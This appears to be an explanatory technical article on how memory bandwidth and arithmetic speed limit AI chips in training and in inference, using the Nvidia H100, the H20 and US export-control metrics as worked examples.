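# Memory bandwidth as a dividing line between training chips and inference chips

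## What AI chips do when they train a model and when they run one

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from or write to its own memory. Manufacturers list it among the main figures on an AI chip's data sheet, in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s). Companies use AI chips to build models, such as those behind chatbots, from data (training) and to run the finished models to produce output (inference). Training depends mostly on how fast a chip calculates, while writing out answers depends mostly on how fast it reads its memory. Because of that difference, some people have asked whether bandwidth could separate the chips governments should worry about from those they can leave alone.

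### Four numbers that describe a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and a buyer can judge most of what the chip can do from four figures. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a convenient example.

Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations per second. It largely decides how long a training run takes, and how long a user who pastes in a long document waits for the first word of the reply. For the H100, Nvidia lists 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1,979 trillion operations per second, on numbers 16 bits long. (The figure is generous, as the legal definition below brings out.)

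Memory bandwidth, 3.35 TB/s on the H100, governs how quickly the rest of the reply appears.

Memory capacity, which is 80 GB on an H100, determines whether a model fits on the chip. A small model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB and fits easily. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers needs 2,000 GB, which would fill 25 H100s and leave no room for working data.

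The fourth number, the speed of the links to other chips, therefore matters for large models. The H100's links carry 900 GB/s. Faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other's results.

A chip's computing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed do not have to rise together. AMD lists its 2026 chip, the MI455X, at 5,030 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, with 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 432 GB of memory and 3.6 TB/s of links to neighbouring chips. That is about seven times the H100's memory bandwidth but only four times its link speed. A designer can also deliberately limit one specification and keep another high, as Nvidia did with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market.

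American export officials look at the same four quantities. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, companies that want case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China must report all four, along with peak power consumption. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the four.

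For arithmetic speed, the law uses a measure of its own, total processing performance or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Data sheets usually include this doubling already, so TPP can usually be calculated by multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

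For chips that handle both "sparse" and "dense" tables of numbers, the formula accepts only the dense figure. In a footnote to a data sheet for the H100, Nvidia (2024) explains that the headline speeds assume sparsity and fall by half without it. (Sparsity here means that many entries in a table are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them.) The calculation for the H100 is therefore:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion dense operations per second

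989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The H100 does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, but on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. When the results differ, a chip's TPP is the highest one. The MI455X comes to about 80,000 at 16 bits and 161,000 at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 161,000, roughly ten times that of the H100.

### SRAM, HBM and GDDR

Bandwidth depends heavily on where the memory sits. The closest kind is SRAM, which is part of the processor itself. It is extremely fast, but it takes up space that the arithmetic circuits also need, so a chip can't hold much of it. AMD's MI455X has 192 MB of SRAM in its main shared cache, which stores data the chip is likely to need again soon. A few chips rely on SRAM far more heavily. The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia sells for inference, has 500 MB of it and reads it at 150 TB/s. A full rack of 256 such chips holds 128 GB of SRAM, less than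 a third of the main memory of one MI455X.

Main memory on most AI chips is DRAM, the denser and slower technology that also serves as working memory in ordinary computers. One form, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is a stack of DRAM dies (slices of silicon) on top of a logic die, with thousands of parallel connections, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). The stacks sit beside the processor in the same package. Another form, graphics memory (GDDR), is used in gaming and workstation cards and consists of separate DRAM chips soldered onto the circuit board around the processor.

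The difference in speed comes mainly from the number of data lines. Each of the MI455X's twelve HBM stacks has an interface 2,048 bits wide, for a total of 24,576 bits. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 GB of GDDR7 on a 512-bit interface, according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*. GDDR7 partly compensates by running each line faster. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists 28 gigabits per second per line, whereas the lines on AMD's chip run at about 7.6. Even so, the card's total bandwidth is 1.79 TB/s, slightly less than that of a single HBM stack on the MI455X.

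| Memory | Location | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | On the processor | MI455X, shared cache | 192 MB | 54 TB/s |
| SRAM | On the processor | Groq 3 LPU | 500 MB | 150 TB/s |
| HBM | In the same package | H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| HBM | In the same package | MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| GDDR | On the circuit board | RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s |

HBM costs roughly three times as much to make as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). The vertical connections that run through the stack use up silicon that could otherwise store data. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* finds that SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 memory stores 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3. The manufacturer also has to stack 9 or 13 layers and join the stack to a processor, which requires packaging techniques that were niche until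 recently.

HBM has lost most of its price premium over conventional memory, at least for now. HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, used to cost four to five times as much as DDR5, the standard memory in servers. In December 2025 TrendForce (2025) expected that gap to shrink to one to two times by the end of 2026, because a shortage had pushed up the price of DDR5. TechInsights found HBM selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM in the second quarter of 2026. Annual contracts had kept HBM prices from rising with the market, and TrendForce estimates that a wafer of HBM has brought in less revenue than a wafer of DDR5 server memory since the first quarter. TechInsights expects the premium to widen again over the rest of the decade.

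### One training step

A language model has a fixed series of layers that combine its input with weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, assigns a probability to each of 128,256 tokens.

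A training step begins with a batch of existing text. In the forward pass, the chip runs the tokens through all the layers and predicts the next token at every position. It can work on all positions at once because the full text is already available. It then compares its predictions with the actual next tokens and calculates an error.

In the backward pass, the chip works through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. These values are called gradients. The weight update then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The chip repeats the whole cycle for many more batches.

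The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. As the lecture slides *COS597A lec1* set out, the forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes twice as many, because at each layer the chip needs one gradient for the weights and another for the intermediate results that it passes back to the layer before. That makes six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and a batch of one million tokens, a single step costs

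6 × 8 billion × 1 million = 48,000 trillion operations,

or a little under 50 seconds on an H100 running at its full dense speed, which real workloads do not reach.

Developers shorten the wait by dividing the batch among many chips. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the weights and processes its own share of the text. The chips then combine their gradients over the links before the update, so that the copies stay identical. When a model is too big for one chip to hold a copy, developers split the model itself across chips, and the links carry more traffic. Training also needs more memory than inference for the same model, because the chips must store gradients and other running totals alongside the weights.

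### One chatbot reply

Inference uses only the forward pass, so the chip calculates no error and leaves the weights unchanged. It has two stages, which load the chip very differently. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research centre imec, explains both.

Suppose a user sends a 500-token prompt. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, much as it would process a passage in training. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. It also creates the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has processed.

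The second stage is decode. The model takes in only the newest token, looks up the earlier ones in the KV cache, and produces one more token, which becomes the input for the next round. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes 299 rounds of decode after prefill, and no round can start before the previous one has finished. In each round, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again, though mixture-of-experts models, which are now common, use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. So decode moves a lot of data for very little calculation, which engineers call low arithmetic intensity.

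Without the KV cache the model would have to process the entire conversation afresh for every new token. The cache takes up room, though. Llama 3-8B has 32 layers, and in each layer it stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or about 131 kB for each token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 1 GB, and 100,000 tokens of context would need 13 GB, not far short of the 16 GB that the weights occupy. The chip has to read the cache in every round too, so decode slows down as the conversation grows.

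Companies that serve many users make decode more efficient by batching, which means the chip handles several conversations in the same round. The number of conversations is the batch size. With a batch size of 32, reading the weights once yields 32 new tokens instead of one. According to imec's guide, total output climbs quickly at first as the batch grows, and each user notices only a slight slowdown. But each user has a separate KV cache, which the chip can't share across users as it does the weights. At large batch sizes or with long conversations, reading the caches takes up more and more of the time. Eventually, extra users add little to total output, and everyone's replies slow down sharply.

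### The search for a dividing line

Governments care about these details because the same hardware serves commercial and military programmes. The United States revised its chip controls in October 2023, giving as a reason that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models that would help it overtake the American and allied militaries (Federal Register, 2023). Development and deployment include both training and inference.

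Controlling every capable chip would impose a heavy burden, much of it on people who pose no danger. Some proposals would instead cap or control only the chips most useful for building dangerous AI. Such a rule needs a property that an inspector can measure and that differs between those chips and the rest, somewhat as the degree of enrichment distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material.

Memory bandwidth is an obvious candidate for dividing training chips from inference chips, because it appears on the data sheet, a laboratory can test it, and it seems to track what a chip is good for. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire writes that bandwidth often matters more than TPP for inference, while training needs plenty of both. (Part of McGuire's explanation concerns traffic between chips, which strictly depends on link speed, not memory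 bandwidth.) Chip makers have begun to design around the same contrast. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* reports that Nvidia announced a chip with GDDR memory for prefill, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, and has since turned to Groq's SRAM chip for decode.

How a government would use such a line depends on whether it worries more about training or inference. A regulator mainly worried about the training of new models might allow chips with fast memory and slow arithmetic, since they look fairly harmless in that respect. A regulator more worried about an adversary running powerful models on a large scale would want to block those same chips. Both policies assume that training and inference will keep placing different demands on hardware.

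## Why writing out text is limited by memory speed and training by arithmetic

A chip running a language model moves numbers between its memory and its processor while also doing arithmetic on them. Whichever takes longer limits the chip's speed. Engineers work out which it will be with the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed in *Roofline* (2008) for understanding ordinary multicore processors.

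### The roofline model

Suppose a task requires N operations and moves M bytes, and a chip can do C operations and move W bytes per second. The arithmetic takes N/C seconds and the memory traffic takes M/W seconds. If the two overlap perfectly, the task lasts as long as the slower one, and the chip works at

speed = the lesser of C and W × N/M

The ratio N/M, in operations per byte, is the task's arithmetic intensity. Williams and colleagues count only bytes that travel to or from DRAM, so a number the chip rereads from its SRAM cache adds nothing to M.

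On a graph of speed against intensity, this formula gives a line that rises and then runs flat. The line flattens at an intensity of C/W, called the ridge point. A task to the left of this point is memory-bound, so faster memory would speed it up but faster arithmetic would not. A task to the right is compute-bound, so only faster arithmetic would speed it up.

Two of Nvidia's chips have ridge points far apart. At 16-bit precision,

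H100: 989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 operations per byte

H20: 148 trillion operations per second ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 37 operations per byte

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic and slightly faster memory. The formula gives these speeds for tasks of different intensity:

| Operations per byte | H100, trillion operations per second | H20, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
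| 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 40 |
| 44 | 148 | 148 |
| 100 | 335 | 148 |
| 295 | 989 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 989 | 148 |

Below 44 operations per byte the H20 is up to 19% faster. Above that the H100 pulls ahead, eventually by a factor of 6.7.

Ridge points tend to rise because arithmetic speed improves faster than memory bandwidth. In 2008, Williams and colleagues described AMD's four-core Opteron, which did over four times as much arithmetic as its two-core predecessor with the same memory bandwidth, raising the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4. Ma and Patterson report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth grew 17-fold. Ridge points have also risen for the shorter numbers used in AI work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the 16-bit ridge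 point of the A100, the H100's predecessor, at 156.

### How batch size changes decode

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its weights for every token. It has P weights of b bytes each, and the chip is decoding a batch of B sequences. In each round the chip reads every weight once, which is P × b bytes. For each sequence it does two operations per weight, so 2PB operations in all. Leaving the KV cache aside for now,

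intensity = 2PB ÷ Pb = 2B/b

Model size cancels out. With 16-bit weights, b is 2, so the intensity equals the batch size. A single conversation therefore gives one operation per byte, and an H100 running it uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives one to two operations per byte for the same case.

Setting 2B/b equal to the ridge point gives the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck:

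B = (b/2) × (C/W)

For 16-bit weights, the threshold is 295 sequences on an H100 and 37 on an H20. Erdil (2025) derives the same threshold in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, and explains why an operator would aim for it. Up to that point, adding a sequence takes no extra time, because the chip has to read the weights anyway. Beyond it, every user waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

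The threshold depends on numerical precision. If the weights take one byte each but the chip still calculates at 16 bits, the thresholds halve, to about 148 and 18. If the chip also calculates at 8 bits, which both chips do twice as fast as at 16, they return to 295 and 37. Dividing a model among several chips doesn't change the thresholds, because total arithmetic speed and bandwidth increase by the same factor.

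### Prefill and training

This calculation depends on how many tokens share one reading of the weights, whether they come from different users or a single text. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook by researchers at Google DeepMind, stresses this because "batch size" often means a count of sequences. Each sequence supplies one token per round during decode but its whole prompt during prefill. A single 500-token prompt therefore has an intensity of about 500 with 16-bit weights, enough to make an H100 compute-bound with one user. An H20 becomes compute-bound at 37 tokens, or a couple of sentences.

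Training goes much further. In one of the textbook's examples, 128 chips share a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, which leaves about 16,000 tokens per chip. At that scale 2B/b overstates the intensity, because the chip also has to move the inputs and outputs of each multiplication. For B tokens and a table of weights with D rows and F columns, all at 16 bits, the full formula is

intensity = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

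With D and F both 8,192, the result is about 3,300 operations per byte. That is 11 times the H100's ridge point and nearly 90 times the H20's, so either chip could lose most of its memory bandwidth and still do these multiplications at full speed.

Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, simulated inference on H100s with one specification changed at a time, using BLOOM-176B, a dense model, divided among eight chips. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% lengthened prefill by only 17%, for two prompts of 1,024 tokens. Halving the arithmetic capacity lengthened decode by only 22%, for a batch of 64. Both phases slowed somewhat, so neither depends on one resource alone, but the results support the view that prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic and decode mainly by memory bandwidth. The researchers went on to design a prefill chip with GDDR memory and a decode chip with less arithmetic capacity.

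Slowing a processor's clock slows its arithmetic, so changing the clock speed is another way to see whether arithmetic limits a task. On an H200, an H100 with faster memory, *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that the matrix multiplications in prefill slow down with the clock, while in decode at a batch size of one, memory limits their speed at any clock setting. These multiplications took up 57–75% of a prefill step and 65–72% of a decode step.

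### A 70-billion-weight model on two chips

A dense model with 70 billion weights at one byte each occupies 70 GB. For every new token the chip has to read all of it, so for one sequence the ceiling is

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

Each token takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20. Prefill looks very different. With 16-bit arithmetic, a 500-token prompt needs 70 trillion operations, or 71 milliseconds on the H100 and 473 on the H20. If the answer is 300 tokens long, the H20 still finishes first, in 5.7 seconds against 6.3. With a 10,000-token prompt and the same answer it needs 14.7 seconds, and the H100 needs 7.7. (These figures assume peak speeds and leave out attention, the part of the model that uses the KV cache.)

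The H100 does better when a service is busy. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 18 simultaneous sequences and produces at most about 1,060 tokens per second in total. The H100 overtakes it at around 22 sequences. With 128 sequences, the H100 could produce about 6,100 tokens per second, or 48 for each user, while each H20 user would get about 8. By this simple calculation, the chip with faster memory is the better inference chip only when few people share it.

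An operator can raise the maximum speed for a single user by dividing the weights among several chips, which read their shares in parallel. As more chips are added, communication between them eventually takes up most of the time. In a simplified calculation for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, Erdil gets a top speed of 234 tokens per second with 26 H100s. Each token takes 4.3 milliseconds, of which about 1.6 go to reading the weights and the rest to communication. Erdil concludes that at this scale communication delay limits speed more than memory bandwidth does.

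### The KV cache limits what batching can do

Because each sequence has its own KV cache, apart from any opening text that several have in common, doubling the batch also doubles the amount of cache to read. The operations per byte of cache stay the same. *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*, a later chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook, adds this to the time for one round of decode:

time = B × K/W + the greater of 2PB/C and Pb/W

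Here K is the size of one sequence's cache in bytes. The second part of the formula is the calculation already made for the weights. The first part grows with the number of sequences and the length of each, and adding arithmetic capacity can't shorten it.

For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 328 kB per token at 16 bits (80 layers, each with two sets of 8 × 128 numbers). Thirty-two conversations of 1,000 tokens add 10 GB to the 70 GB of one-byte weights that the chip reads in each round. At 8,000 tokens they add 84 GB, which is more than the weights. If a reasoning model has written 32,000 tokens of working for each of 32 users, the caches total 336 GB. A single H100 couldn't hold that, so the operator would have to use several, and the caches would account for over four-fifths of their memory traffic.

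It follows that intensity has an upper limit however large the batch. In a very large batch the weights become a negligible share of the traffic for each sequence. What remains is 140 billion operations on the weights, plus attention, which does 8 operations for each byte of cache in this model:

highest intensity = 140 billion ÷ (328,000 × tokens of context) + 8

At about 1,500 tokens of context, this limit is 295 operations per byte, which is the H100's ridge point at 16 bits. With any longer context, no batch size can bring an H100 to that point. For an H20, the cutoff is about 14,700 tokens. At 32,000 tokens the limit falls to 21 operations per byte, so decode is memory-bound even on the H20, despite its low arithmetic throughput.

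*WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two small models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-3.5B, which pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. Unless the passes share a cache, a layer's highest arithmetic intensity is 5 to 22 times lower than the ridge points of the two chips studied. It could reach them only with fewer than about 200 tokens of context.

These limits depend on the design of the model. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, calculates that Qwen3 32B reads 4.3 GB of cache per token at a context of 32,000 tokens, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reads 1.15 GB. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed cache and does more arithmetic to use it. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) puts the intensity of this kind of attention at about 242 operations per byte at 16 bits. That is close to the ridge point of the H800, a Chinese-market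 version of the H100 with the same arithmetic and memory speed, and far above the ridge point of 31 for the H20-3e, a later H20 with 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. DeepSeek's attention is therefore compute-bound on the H20-3e, even with a single user and a long context.

### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

Mixture-of-experts models use few of their weights per token because most layers contain separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to 8. In total, it uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights per token (*Entries for July 14, 2026*, 2026).

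For a single user this is a great help, since the chip reads only the experts it needs. Batching then works poorly at first, because different tokens go to different experts. Erdil gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch of B tokens uses, if each token picks its experts independently and evenly:

share used = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B

The ratio s of total experts to experts used per token is 32 for DeepSeek-V3. One token uses 3% of the experts in a layer, 8 tokens together use 22%, and 32 tokens use 64%. The chip therefore reads about 20 times as much expert data for a batch of 32 tokens as for a single token. With a dense model, it would read the same amount of data for both.

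Once a batch is large enough to use nearly every expert, additional sequences share the same weight reads, but each expert processes only one token in 32. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic intensity of the expert layers as twice the average number of tokens per expert. The H100's ridge point at 8 bits is 591. To reach it, each expert needs about 295 tokens, which takes a batch of some 9,400 sequences. The H20 needs a batch of about 1,200 sequences.

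Operators can gather batches of that size by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling their users. According to StepFun's report, DeepSeek-V3 requires 320 chips for one decoding installation. But larger installations bring more traffic between chips, and users want quick replies. Erdil calculates that the best compromise for DeepSeek-V3 is 54 H100s and a batch of 247, or fewer than 8 tokens per expert. That is far from the ridge point, even with the helper model Erdil assumes, which drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check.

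Training avoids this difficulty because its batches are so large. In a batch of 2 million tokens, each of DeepSeek-V3's experts handles 62,500 tokens on average. Mixture-of-experts designs thus make decode more dependent on memory while leaving training compute-bound. Ma and Patterson likewise find that these designs help training and make inference harder.

### What chips achieve in practice

The roofline gives an upper limit on speed, and real systems fall short of it because of factors it leaves out. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, processing one sequence at a time. An L4, a small inference card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, ran Qwen-2.5-7B at 81% of the speed that its memory allowed. An H100, with 11 times the bandwidth, reached 27% of its own limit and was less than four times as fast as the L4.

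This is partly because a computer's main processor has to start each of the many small programs that make up a decode step. On a slow card, the memory traffic hides that delay. In Chen's tests, replaying the whole sequence from one command made the H100 26% faster and the L4 3% faster. Serving software often already includes this optimisation, so a commercial service should come closer to the ceiling than Chen's main results suggest. Still, the measurements show that doubling bandwidth need not double speed.

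The KV cache has a larger effect as batches grow. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) profiled four small models on an H100, with requests averaging 161 input tokens and 338 output tokens. Increasing the batch from 1 sequence to 256 raised OPT-2.7B's throughput by a factor of 34. They found that gains level off because attention saturates the memory bandwidth, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity. Attention did between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at every batch size, and at the largest batches it spent more than half of its cycles waiting for data. In OPT-1.3B, attention grew from about 5% of the decode time to over 40%.

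The test setup exaggerates the problem in some ways. The chip was an unusual H100 with 64 GB of memory and about half the normal bandwidth, and the four models lack a feature of Llama 3 that lets several parts of attention share one cache. But the setup also understates the problem, because the conversations were only about 500 tokens long and a reasoning model can easily write 20 times that.

StepFun measured Step-3, a large model it designed for low-cost decoding, which has 316 billion weights and uses 38 billion per token. With 4,000 tokens of context, it produced 4,039 tokens per second per chip while giving each user at least 20 tokens per second. That implies around 200 sequences per chip. By StepFun's own count of operations per token, the chips were using about 18% of their peak 8-bit arithmetic, assuming they were as fast as an H100. DeepSeek-V3 reached 2,324 tokens per second per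 chip in the same test.

| Measurement | Model | Chip | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Qwen-2.5-7B | L4 | 1 | 81% of peak bandwidth |
| Chen | Qwen-2.5-7B | H100 | 1 | 27% of peak bandwidth, 14.8 ms per token |
| Recasens and colleagues | OPT-2.7B | H100, 64 GB | 1 | 225 tokens per second |
| Recasens and colleagues | OPT-2.7B | H100, 64 GB | 256 | 7,607 tokens per second |
| Recasens and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | H100, 64 GB | 128 | Attention reads at 1.53 of a possible 1.63 TB/s |
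| Recasens and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | H100, 64 GB | 80 | Attention reads at 1.51 of a possible 1.63 TB/s |
| *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* | Step-3 | Nvidia Hopper generation | About 200 per chip | 4,039 tokens per second per chip |

### The parts of training that wait for memory

Large matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training, but a training step also contains operations that do little work per byte. Attention used to be the most important of these. In standard attention, the chip compares every token in a text with every other, writes the resulting table of scores to memory and reads it back several times. For a text of 4,096 tokens, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates 138 MB of traffic in each of attention's parallel parts, or heads, and an intensity of 62 operations per byte, which is 40% of the A100's ridge point.

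A technique called FlashAttention removes most of this traffic by working through the table in small tiles that fit in the processor's SRAM, never writing the whole table to main memory. Traffic falls to about 4 MB and the intensity rises to 13 times the ridge point, so arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, now limits the speed on the same chip.

Other steps, such as rescaling a layer's results or setting some of them to zero at random, stay memory-bound because the chip does only a few operations on each number it reads. Programmers often merge these steps with adjacent ones so that the chip reads and writes memory less often.

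The weight update has very low intensity too. Adam, a widely used method, keeps two running averages for every weight. If all the numbers take four bytes, the chip reads the weight, its gradient and both averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. This moves 28 bytes for roughly a dozen operations. A model with 8 billion weights therefore moves 224 GB per update, which takes 67 milliseconds at an H100's bandwidth. The forward and backward passes over a million tokens would take the same chip nearly 50 seconds, so the update adds little to training time unless the batch is small.

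In a large training run, the links between chips are more likely to cause delays. The roofline calculation also applies to them, with link speed in place of memory bandwidth. In How To Scale Your Model's example, two of Google's TPU v5e chips share a multiplication over a 45 GB/s link. To stay compute-bound, they need about 4,400 operations per byte sent, compared with 240 per byte read from memory.

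Reinforcement learning makes decode part of training, because the model has to write out its attempts at a task before the developer can score them. StepFun gives faster reinforcement learning as one reason for making decode cheap.

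## The Nvidia H20, a chip with little arithmetic and fast memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers in late 2023. It is from the same Hopper generation as the H100 and matches or beats it in everything except arithmetic. It is the clearest real example of what people call an inference chip. Chinese companies run it on a large scale, so we can compare the calculations above with measurements.

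### Fitting the limits of October 2023

The first American limits, in October 2022, covered arithmetic and link speed. Nvidia complied by selling China the H800, whose links run at 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. The October 2023 revision dropped link speed. It judged data-centre chips by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The controls applied to four combinations:

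| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Licence or advance notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence or advance notice |

The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and its silicon measures about 814 mm², the same as the H100's. That gives

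148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists the same density, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The H20 therefore falls outside the third row of the table by 32 points of TPP, or 1.3%, and outside the fourth by a slightly wider margin in density. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

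The density limit explains why Nvidia used such a large piece of silicon for so little arithmetic. On anything smaller than 740 mm², 2,368 TPP would have come to a density of 3.2 or more, so Nvidia kept the full-size chip and disabled much of it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports the loss of cores, which alone would have left 59% of the H100's arithmetic. The H20 has 15%, so each remaining core must multiply matrices at only about a quarter of the rate of an H100 core. Other kinds of calculation slowed less, which is probably why the one synthetic benchmark Wccftech describes showed a drop of just 28%.

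Neither TPP nor density includes memory. The H100 has five 16 GB stacks of HBM, and adding a sixth at the same speed would bring the total to 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s, which is the H20's specification. Link speed no longer counted either, so Nvidia could restore the links to 900 GB/s.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 989 | 148 | 15% |
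| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |

### Where "20% faster" comes from

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in April 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and urged the government to stop H20 exports. In a footnote, it conceded that the H100 is much better for pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. The footnote cites the November 2023 article by Patel and colleagues, who wrote that one of the new Chinese-market chips was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference".

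At that point Nvidia had product samples but had not begun mass production. Only paying subscribers can read the article's discussion of performance, and IFP repeats the figure without giving the model, batch size or prompt length. A reader of IFP's piece could easily take the figure for a general property of the chip.

The H20 should have an advantage of about 19% in small-batch decode, judging only by the memory bandwidths on the data sheets (4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.19).

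The H20's extra memory capacity can add to that. With one-byte weights, the 70-billion-weight model from the last section takes up 70 GB, and each 8,000-token conversation needs 2.6 GB of KV cache. After loading the weights, a single H100 has 10 GB left, enough for three conversations, and a single H20 has 26 GB, enough for nine. The H20 could produce about 385 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 130. This is an extreme case, because the model barely fits on the H100. With the model spread over eight chips, the H20s would have only 22% more room for cache than the H100s.

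The advantage can also almost disappear. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) calculated limits for a model of DeepSeek-V3.2's type on 16 H20s, with every layer split between them. For one user at a time, each token takes at least 4.9 milliseconds, including 0.6 milliseconds to read the weights and 4.0 milliseconds of delays in exchanging results between chips. With H100s and the same delays, the slower memory would add about 0.1 milliseconds, or 2%.

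The figure is wrong for prefill. Liu estimates that prefill for an 8,000-token prompt takes at least 256 milliseconds on 16 H20s and about 38 milliseconds on 16 H100s, assuming the chips reach half their peak arithmetic speed.

So the claim applies to decode with few users, especially for dense models on one or a few chips. In the simple calculation, the H100 was already ahead once each chip handled more than roughly 20 sequences at once, and the published measurements come from services much busier than that.

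### Measured speeds

The most detailed results come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company whose engineers run DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives speeds for three levels of service, which differ mainly in how many conversations each chip handles at once. All three run decode on 16 chips, with a helper model that drafts one or two tokens ahead.

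Each chip produced 423 tokens per second when handling 12 conversations, 675 with 32, and 714 with 48. The increase from 32 to 48 conversations, or 50%, raised output by only 6% and cut the speed for each user from 21 to 15 tokens per second. The engineers report that arithmetic and communication were both approaching saturation.

Experiments with the helper model show that the H20's spare arithmetic capacity runs out as the chip serves more conversations at once. Checking more drafted tokens requires more calculation but little extra memory traffic. At one conversation per chip, drafting three tokens ahead instead of one raised output by 21%, from 43 to 52 tokens per second. At 32 conversations per chip, a longer draft cut output by 18%, because the chip was compute-bound and wasted work on drafts that the main model rejected.

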